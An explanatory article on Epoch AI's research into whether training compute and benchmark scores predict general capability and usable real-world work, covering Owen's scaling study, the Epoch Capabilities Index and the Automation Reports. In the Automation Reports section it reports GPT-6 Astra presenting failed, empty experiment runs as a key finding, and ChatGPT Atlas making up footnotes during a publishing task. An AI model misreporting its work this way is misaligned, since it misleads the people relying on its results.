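# Epoch AI's research on whether benchmark gains predict broad capability and economic value

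## What Epoch AI studies, and how well training compute predicts benchmark scores

Epoch AI is a research institute that measures trends in artificial intelligence. It tracks how much computing power, data and money go into AI systems, and what the systems can do as a result. Jaime Sevilla directs the institute and Yafah Edelman heads its data and trends work, according to *AI in 2040*, an Epoch AI podcast with both of them. Much of Epoch's research is about whether quantities that are easy to measure now can predict what AI will be able to do later, and what that will be worth.

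A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. MMLU, for instance, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions that test knowledge of the world, and the score is the percentage a model answers correctly. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens needs about 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

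A forecast of economic value from training compute depends on four links. First, more training compute has to raise benchmark scores. Second, higher scores on many benchmarks have to mean greater general capability, which Epoch measures on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Third, greater capability has to mean more finished work of a usable standard. Capable models can still fall well short of this. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee. Fourth, that work has to raise economic output. Epoch's main test of the first link dates from 2023.

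### Owen's study

By 2023, AI developers could predict a language model's loss well. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and it falls smoothly as models and datasets grow. But it is of little use for judging whether a model can do algebra. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), Epoch AI researcher David Owen studied whether benchmark scores are predictable too, and he posted a paper version in January 2024. The data covered 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, across a roughly 100,000-fold range of compute. The scores came from MMLU and from BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of language tasks.

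Owen first had to put all the models on one axis. Two models with equal raw compute can differ in quality, because one of them may be too large for its dataset or too small. The standard scaling law, from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, handles this by treating model size and data separately:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. Owen used a law of this kind to estimate each model's loss, then converted that loss into "scaled compute", the compute needed to reach the same loss with the best balance of model size and data.

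The next step was to fit an S-curve, or sigmoid, to the scores. In its simplest form it is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

where x is the logarithm of scaled compute, a sets how steeply the score climbs and b sets where the climb happens. Suppose, as an illustration, that a is 2 and x counts orders of magnitude. A model that scores 12% would reach 50% with ten times the compute, and 88% with a hundred times. Lower down, the same tenfold increase lifts the score only from 0.2% to 2%, which is easy to mistake for noise. This is why Owen found that prediction needs some existing progress: weak models alone give little warning of a steep rise.

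To test the curve's predictions, Owen hid the scores of the strongest models, fitted the curve to the rest and compared its extrapolation with the hidden scores. Extrapolations across one order of magnitude of compute had an average absolute error of 6 percentage points for overall performance on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult BIG-Bench tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. Over half of the individual tasks had errors below 10%, but some had much larger errors, particularly multiple-choice tasks.

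Averages are easier to predict because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If 23 tasks had independent errors of 18 points each, the error of their average would be 18/√23, or about 4 points. The real figure was 6, which suggests that the tasks share some of their errors. If every pair of tasks had the same correlation ρ between its errors, the error of the average would be 18 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/23), and a ρ of just 0.07 would give 6 points. Even that weak a correlation would keep the error from falling below about 5 points, however many tasks one added. Tasks could share errors because a model with unusually good training data will probably do better than predicted on many of them at once.

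Six points is a good result for a method that uses a single input, but it still leaves a wide range for how much compute a given score will take. In Owen's extrapolation, BIG-Bench scores pass the human level of 80% at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute, but the chance that they have passed it reaches about 90% only at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly eight times as much.

### Why single tasks are hard to predict

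Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) later explained part of the trouble with multiple-choice tasks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, which studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. A model earns the point on a question if it gives the right answer a higher probability than any of the listed wrong ones, so a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too. For example, a model might put 35% on the right answer and 30% on the nearest wrong one, while a larger model might put 40% on the right answer and 45% on that wrong one. The larger model loses the point even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the smaller model did. Schaeffer and colleagues show that each step in turning probabilities into a score weakens the statistical relationship with compute.

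Predictions are much more accurate when all the models share one training recipe. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 small models and used them to predict the scores of two much larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Together, the small models used 1% of the compute of the large ones. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the predicted score on MMLU was 51.3% and the actual score was 51.6%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the predicted score was 52.7% and the actual score was 63.8%. The average error over eight tasks was about 4 points, even though the larger model used about 200 times the compute of the largest small one. Owen's error was much higher, at 18 points, over a smaller increase in compute, though Bhagia and colleagues left out two tasks on which their small models did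 not improve steadily.

Some researchers predict a task-specific loss from compute, then predict the benchmark score from that loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) skips the first step and fits accuracy Q directly to compute with −log Q = A/C^α, after adjusting for random guessing. On models with up to 6.7 times more compute than those in the fit, the average error over twelve benchmarks was 2 points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that learns from past score curves. The network's average error on 66 tasks is 1.99%, against 3.56% for logistic curves.

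Results like these are useful to a developer planning its next model, but Epoch has a harder problem because it wants to forecast models from many developers with different data and methods. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) show that the relationship is fragile when conditions vary. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which training dataset looked better. However, their standard is stricter than Owen's. They looked for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss and counted sudden S-shaped rises as irregular, so a sigmoid might fit some of the 28 failures. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a more hopeful finding from this literature, that loss tracks capability across changes in scale and architecture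 as long as the pretraining data stay the same.

### Training on the test task

Training data also affect scores in a way that has less to do with general ability. Developers increasingly train models on material that resembles the benchmarks, such as questions with answers. This differs from cheating by training on the actual test questions, and Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable. They compared 56 models and found that, at equal compute, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After they gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, the gap fell to half a point on both benchmarks, which was not statistically significant.

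Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested whether the newer models had memorised the questions, using two benchmarks on which those models had no clear lead. When they rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models gained a large lead, which suggests practice with the format rather than memorisation.

A curve fitted to older models' compute and scores will underestimate newer models' scores, partly because newer models are better prepared for the tests. But once all the models had equal preparation, compute explained the scores better. The share of variance that the fitted curve accounted for rose from 94% to 99% on MMLU and from 90% to 96% on GSM8K.

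### Compute or the calendar

If training methods improve every year, a model's release date adds information beyond its compute. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. Two methods predict the score directly from compute or release date by fitting an S-curve. The other four first predict a general measure of capability, then use it to predict the score. That measure is either Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer, or the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

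| Intermediate measure | Error starting from compute | Error starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The errors are in percentage points and cover only frontier models (the best at a given date or level of compute). They are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses more weight than Owen's averages do, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. There were few frontier models to test on, and the ranking is noisy. Compute and date did about equally well when used directly, but combining the date with a general measure of capability improved the predictions. For models of all kinds, compute was the better single predictor, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6 for the date. This makes sense because weak models come out every month, so a date is informative only about the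 best ones.

### The forecasts for 2030, checked in 2026

Owen's later forecasts for Epoch also predict scores from dates. Epoch's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, argues that compute drives AI progress. But it forecasts benchmark scores by fitting S-curves to the best score at each date, without using compute as an input. These forecasts therefore test whether trends continue, whatever the cause.

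On these curves, models would solve SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, in 2026, the research engineering tasks of RE-Bench in 2027, and open-ended questions about biology protocols by 2030. It is too early to check the last two forecasts. The best SWE-bench score was around 70% when the report came out, and Pimpale and colleagues had forecast 87% for January 2026 with well-tuned software around the model. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* leave out SWE-bench and give results on other coding tests, 74.1% on DeepSWE and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so they cannot be used to check the SWE-bench forecasts.

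Mathematics allows a better check. FrontierMath is Epoch's benchmark of very hard problems whose answers a program can verify, with Tier 4 the hardest group. The 2030 report forecast that models could solve FrontierMath as early as 2027. In October 2025 the best single run scored 29%, and Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) noted that the report's curve reached 70% in the first half of 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. In early 2026, an Anthropic model had scored below 10% on Tier 4. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on Tier 4, so models had largely solved the benchmark ahead of the forecast.

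It is hard to say how far ahead, because the benchmark changed in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems; Epoch had originally estimated an error rate of 7%. If a problem has a wrong answer key, a model that solves it gets no credit. The 2025 scores may therefore have been too low, and some of the later rise may come from the corrections. The 2030 report had assumed that such errors would make little difference to its curves.

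The report missed a larger advance, on a task it had identified as hard to forecast. It said AI had shown little improvement on the task "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem", so there was no trend to extend. It considered success before 2030 plausible but gave no date. A year later, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186, down from the previous best bound of 240. Ordinary use has grown too. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI help in August 2026, up from 4% in April. An essay in Epoch's newsletter, *What AI can currently do is not the story*, had warned of this kind of error, arguing that extrapolation works for tasks AI can already do to some degree but badly underestimates progress on the rest.

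### Higher scores at equal compute

Even where a trend exists, training compute leaves much of the variation in scores unexplained. Epoch AI reports that it accounts for only 45% of the variance across models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Part of the remainder comes from how people run a model after training. Pimpale and colleagues got 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple setup. The best public setup using the same model got 62.2%. This 29-point difference, with identical training compute, is almost five times Owen's error for BIG-Bench Hard.

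Reasoning models, which developers began to release in September 2024, widen this gap. They learn to work through a problem at length before answering, so they use much more compute when used, which forecasts based on training compute don't count. Pimpale and colleagues also left it out, and warned that their forecasts might be too low as a result. In its 2030 report, Epoch AI replies that reasoning models also improve with more training compute, and that GPT-4.5, a very large model, scored about where the older trend would put it. Both points are fair and support the idea that compute matters, but forecasters now have to account for several kinds of compute, which they can't do with a single curve.

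The effect also depends on the subject. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute, which excludes the later stages of training. They then checked whether newer open models exceeded this ceiling. The ceiling hardly moved between mid-2024 and early 2025 on four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, but it kept rising on hard mathematics problems. Base models were already near the ceiling on knowledge questions and far below it on mathematics, so better methods after pretraining had much more room to raise mathematics scores. An old compute curve may therefore still predict scores on a knowledge test but be badly out of date for a reasoning test.

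Most developers of frontier models no longer publish how much compute they use for training, so Pimpale and colleagues based their own predictions only on release dates. Anyone comparing these models has to work from their benchmark scores.

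## Combining many benchmarks into one scale: the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark can compare two models only if their scores fall between its floor and its ceiling. The first two GPT models would both get 0% on FrontierMath, although the second was much more capable. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of ambiguous pronouns. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. According to Epoch AI, this tends to happen within one to three years. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. Tracking progress for longer requires moving from one benchmark to the next, but 40% on one does not mean the same as 40% on another.

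### Saturation and its remedies

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, and research engineer Tom Adamczewski argued in a 2026 episode of the institute's podcast that saturation is less alarming than it looks. Burnham's main example was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It was finished at the end of 2023, before reasoning models existed, and in Burnham's view it saturated only in the winter of 2025. It lasted that long because its makers had many experts review each question and try out each other's. Burnham also thinks a benchmark that models solve on the day it comes out is still useful, because it shows what they can do. Adamczewski accepted that harder tasks cost more to write, but he expects the answers to be worth more as AI becomes more powerful.

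They suggested that developers could try a few sample tasks on current models before spending months on the rest. Developers could also pay people to grade work that a program cannot check, or choose a kind of task whose difficulty has almost no upper limit, as Adamczewski did with MirrorCode. In MirrorCode, a model has to rebuild a program from scratch. It can read the program's documentation and run the program, but cannot see its code. The programs range from tiny utilities to about 100,000 lines. Even so, models could do many of the early tasks before the benchmark was released, including a 16,000-line program that Adamczewski guessed would take an engineer several weeks.

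New benchmarks can therefore keep showing what the best models can and can't do. They are less useful for measuring the speed of progress over several years, because few people run old models on new tests.

### How the index works

The ECI addresses this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

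expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, meaning how fast the expected score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. This is the same S-curve that Owen used, with capability in place of compute. Epoch estimates all three quantities from the scores alone, without using compute or release dates.

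Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles).

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

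The last row follows from the formula. A score of 20% means that α × (C − D) is −1.39, and a score of 80% means it is 1.39, so the difference in C between the two scores is 2.77/α. A steep benchmark like ARC-AGI separates models of similar ability well, but only over a narrow range.

Models that took more than one benchmark link the tests together. Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 73% on the old one and 27% on the new one. The formula places this model 10 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 20 points harder. If an early model scored 50% on the old benchmark and a recent model scored 50% on the new one, the two models are 20 points apart, even though they never took the same test. Epoch works out these positions using all the scores at once. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists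 59 benchmarks and reports that 264 models have an ECI.

Benchmark scores don't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. A model's ECI can change when Epoch adds new results, even if that model has no new scores, so an ECI value should be reported with its date.

Epoch adjusts the raw scores before combining them. Random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test gets 25%, so Epoch rescales the scores to make 25% count as zero, and a raw 40% becomes 20%. Epoch also adjusts for faulty questions, which lower the highest score a model can expect. Because of errors in the original FrontierMath, a perfect model could expect only 57% on Tiers 1 to 3, so a raw 40% becomes 70%. Epoch uses each model's best result across settings such as thinking effort. It also requires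 at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores outside that range carry little information.

### The Bayesian version

Until November 2026, Epoch estimated the index by finding the single set of values that fitted best. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a method that gives a probability distribution for every capability, difficulty and slope. A model's ECI is now the mean of its capability distribution, and Epoch publishes a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability. The method can also give the probability that one model is more capable than another, which *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts at 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% for Astra over Claude Fable 5.1. For models stronger than GPT-4, the change moved scores by only about one point on average.

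The new method uses a distribution that cannot produce scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes a score of 100% to 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected that this choice affects the results. It could, because under the index's formula, a model needs 11 more ECI points for an expected score of 99.9% than for one of 99% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21. A model's other scores limit the effect, but the best models are reaching 100% more often. Epoch calculates its published ranges as if 99.9% were the actual score, so they don't include the uncertainty from this choice.

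### What the index shows

The values below are from 1 September 2026, before the change of method.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

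Epoch AI drew one straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release and another through 10 models that led the non-reasoning group. The reasoning line has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The non-reasoning line, which runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rose by 6 points a year.

These rates help explain why benchmarks saturate so fast. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes about eleven months to go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and two and a half years on one like WeirdML. At 6 points a year, it would take more than two years on the ARC-AGI-like benchmark and almost six on the WeirdML-like one. A benchmark lasts longer if its tasks vary widely in difficulty, because this makes the slope shallower.

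Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a new record of 174, compared with 169 for GPT-6 Astra. The September trend line puts a record-setting model released that day at about 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the top of the range. This could be the start of faster growth, but about one model in twenty should score above such a range by chance. The comparison also mixes two methods, since the score of 174 comes from the Bayesian method and the trend line from the old one. Bogaart and colleagues caution that the result is a single data point.

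### The Rosetta Stone paper

The index's method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Google DeepMind funded the paper and employed two of its five authors, but the index belongs to Epoch alone, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

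They found that the frontier was rising by 0.55 of their units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. One unit is roughly 24 ECI points, judging by the two models that anchor the index, so this is about 13 points a year. If the trend continued, they expected three more jumps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 by October 2028. On the same rough conversion, their trend would have put the frontier in the mid-160s by November 2026, well below Fable 5.2's score. The paper also shows that a forecast made this way in September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models were just arriving.

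Ho and colleagues also estimated how fast training methods improve. They assumed that capability C depends on training compute F as

C = k × log F + b

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, since each generation shares one training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

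This estimate is very uncertain, because k appears in an exponent and three model families are not enough to estimate it precisely. LLaMA 2 gives a factor of 4 and LLaMA 3.1 a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. The formula also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test.

Researchers can also use the scale to detect a sudden speed-up in AI progress, for example if AI began to automate AI research. Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the speed of progress, and their test detected it within two to three months. But the test also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no speed-up. Someone who gave a speed-up a 20% chance beforehand should raise that only to about 40% after an alarm, even if the test caught every real speed-up. On the historical data, the test found that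 progress became 1.95 times as fast around April 2024, just under the threshold of 2. Epoch returned to the question in an April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*. In *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*, Barry called the evidence for an acceleration with reasoning models "pretty conclusive".

### Why scores rise together

A single scale makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and Epoch AI found that they do. It compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Part of this correlation arises because later models are better at nearly everything, so almost any two benchmarks with scores for models from 2019 to 2025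 will rank them similarly.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham used principal component analysis to look for patterns in benchmark scores beyond their common trend. The largest component explained about half of the variance, and every benchmark contributed positively to it. A second component was only borderline significant. Models high on it did well at tasks that require using a computer and badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, so Burnham named it "Claudiness". Burnham filled in many missing scores with scores from similar models, which probably makes the data look more orderly than they are.

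Burnham offers two explanations for the large component. In what he calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers who raise it improve performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers improve them all at the same time because customers want them. Both worlds would produce nearly the same benchmark scores, but they differ on tasks that no developer has worked on. In the deep world, a model with a higher ECI should do better on such a task, while in the contingent world someone has to fund work on it first.

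Burnham took Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. The large sums that developers spend on training data for particular industries also support this view. However, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game whose name Epoch keeps secret, and which developers are unlikely to have trained on. Models also do nearly as well on MirrorCode in rare programming languages as in common ones. These results show that some skills transfer, but they come from puzzles and programming, where a program can check the answer. The essay leaves open how far skills carry over to work that is harder to check.

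### Whether equal steps are equal gains

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the scores cannot establish this, because the size of each step depends on the S-curve that Epoch chose. If someone stretched the top of the scale and bent every benchmark's curve to match, the predicted scores would be exactly the same, but the steps would have different sizes. The data determine the order of the models, but the spacing depends on the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same basic shape. Lewis sees no good reason why chess puzzles and science questions should share one.

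Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI estimated that the horizon doubled about every 5 points. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year would make the horizon about seven times as long each year.

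Time horizons are not obviously the better measure of ability. METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Lewis points out that if ability were proportional to the horizon, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI combined.

Lewis's objection barely affects the ranking of models or the broad upward trend. Lewis finds a correlation of about 0.97 between ECI values and the models' simple rank order, and expects other reasonable curves to give a similar picture. The objection matters more for the claim that progress sped up in 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, concentrated on the strengths of reasoning models: mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis finds that benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. The index may therefore have begun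 to measure something that reasoning models are especially good at, which would look like an acceleration.

Steeper slopes do not prove this, because the model estimates slopes and can allow for them. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Epoch found the same acceleration in METR's time horizons, but METR also combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and Lewis thinks this could produce a similar bend. METR's results are also now an input to the ECI, so agreement between the two is weaker support than it seems. The rise of 14 points a year is better supported than the comparison with 6, because the comparison spans the change in benchmarks.

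### Whether one axis is enough

GPT-6 Astra nearly solved FrontierMath Tier 4 but scored much lower on the coding test DeepSWE. DeepSWE may simply be harder, so these scores don't show that the model is better at mathematics than at software. Epoch therefore also calculates versions of the index that use benchmarks from only one field. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Barry reports in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost* that, by these measures, Claude models do better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general scores would suggest.

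Epoch AI scales each field's index to match the general index, so these versions can only show how a model's profile compares with other models', not whether AI as a whole is further ahead in one field than in another. They also require scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the field, which will be harder to find in mathematics if the best models keep saturating the tests.

A single score is still a good summary for many purposes. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variance in Ho and colleagues' data. The prediction errors followed a pattern, with Claude models scoring higher than predicted on coding and Gemini models scoring higher than predicted on a test of recognising places in images. Researchers also disagree about how many dimensions capability has. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension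 and language modelling) with another that year that found one.

The choice of benchmarks can change which model ranks higher. The company Artificial Analysis publishes its own index of agentic work, coding and reasoning. According to the AI vendor Vellum, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.7 on that index and GPT-6 Astra scores 61.2, whereas Epoch puts the chance that Astra is the more capable of the two at 99%. Epoch's probability accounts for noise in the scores it has, but not for its choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in Epoch's index.

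A single axis works as well as it does partly because language models are similar to one another. Lewis expects it would work much less well if people took the same benchmarks, because people and models find different things hard. The ECI is therefore better for measuring how far a model has advanced beyond earlier models than how close it is to doing a person's job.

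## From benchmark scores to real work

An index built from benchmarks can't be closer to real work than the benchmarks are, and researchers designed many of them for another purpose. Epoch's 2025 essay *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts* argues that researchers around 2016 did not expect language models to do economically useful work soon, so they wrote cheap, simple tasks that stood in for real ones. WinoGrande, for example, tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, which is not a job anyone is hired to do. Models then improved faster than the designers had expected.

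Newer tests have the same problem, but low expectations don't explain it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives other reasons. Designers often set a benchmark's difficulty based on what earlier models could do rather than what a competent person can do. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train models towards the test, and this explained nearly all of the newer models' lead on GSM8K.

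A program can check a number or run code, but it can't easily tell whether a report is clear. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), researcher Anson Ho compares AI benchmarking to searching under a streetlight, because researchers track what they can easily measure. Ho's main example is GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, which took hundreds of experts to build. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval soon after the benchmark's release, yet in February 2026 Ho still saw only muted effects on the economy.

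GDPval also leaves out much of what people do at work. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* compares benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. GDPval covered 47.8% of human work activities, the most of any single benchmark, and all the benchmarks together covered only 56.5%.

### Ho's attempt to automate his own job

Ho instead gave AI actual tasks from Epoch and checked whether the results were good enough to use. He chose three tasks he expected to be hard and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get an AI agent to do it.

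The first task was to rebuild the interactive website for GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI automation, which has more than forty parameters. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced a working site, but it lacked some features and many of its predictions were far from the real model's.

For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write a newsletter article from survey data Ho supplied. The first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions. Ho gave about forty comments over two rounds. The revisions fixed some problems, but others appeared, and in the end Ho preferred to rewrite the article from scratch.

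The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter platform. The work is tedious and takes Ho about two hours. Claude struggled even to copy and paste the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, moved the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

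Ho gave each task a 5–10% chance of success by the end of 2026, and expected the chance to reach 50% between late 2027 and early 2029. Ho's date for the article was the latest, although Ho finds writing one much easier than building the website. Ho doesn't expect to lose the job as soon as AI can do all three tasks, because people move on to whatever AI still does badly. For example, if Claude wrote better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, the staff would concentrate on asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

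### The Automation Reports

Epoch expanded Ho's experiment into an evaluation called the Epoch Automation Reports and published the first results in October 2026. According to *The Epoch Brief*, six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

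Epoch AI graded the work by hand, using the standards it applies to its own staff. A model's rubric score is the share of quality requirements its work met. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

Hong and colleagues caution that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements. If an employee had submitted any of these pieces of work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

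In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failed runs as a key finding about the models' abilities. A mistake like this is hard to catch because the write-up can look reasonable to anyone who doesn't inspect the runs, and correcting it means repeating the experiment.

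In graphic design, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to learn from, but it produced a cluttered graph, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. In general, the leading models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled with both.

Epoch found a similar weakness in a test of AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which agents try to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they have not seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the improvement from the human researchers' method.

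AI reached Epoch's standard on one task, chart-making. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch removed the task from the evaluation and now partly automates it in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, only those it can't do will remain, and the average score could stay well below 100% even as AI takes over more of the work.

Epoch ran another round in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which top the ECI. Fable 5.2 fell short even though its ECI is about 8 points higher than Fable 5.1's, a gain equal to roughly seven months of progress at the recent rate.

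### Why steady progress can change work suddenly

Suppose that a piece of work is usable only if it meets all ten of its requirements, and that a model has the same chance of meeting each one, independently of the others.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising the success rate on each requirement from 65% to 80% adds 9 percentage points to the share of usable work, while raising it from 80% to 95% adds 49. An employer who wants only finished work would barely notice the first improvement, but the second could change how the whole job is done.

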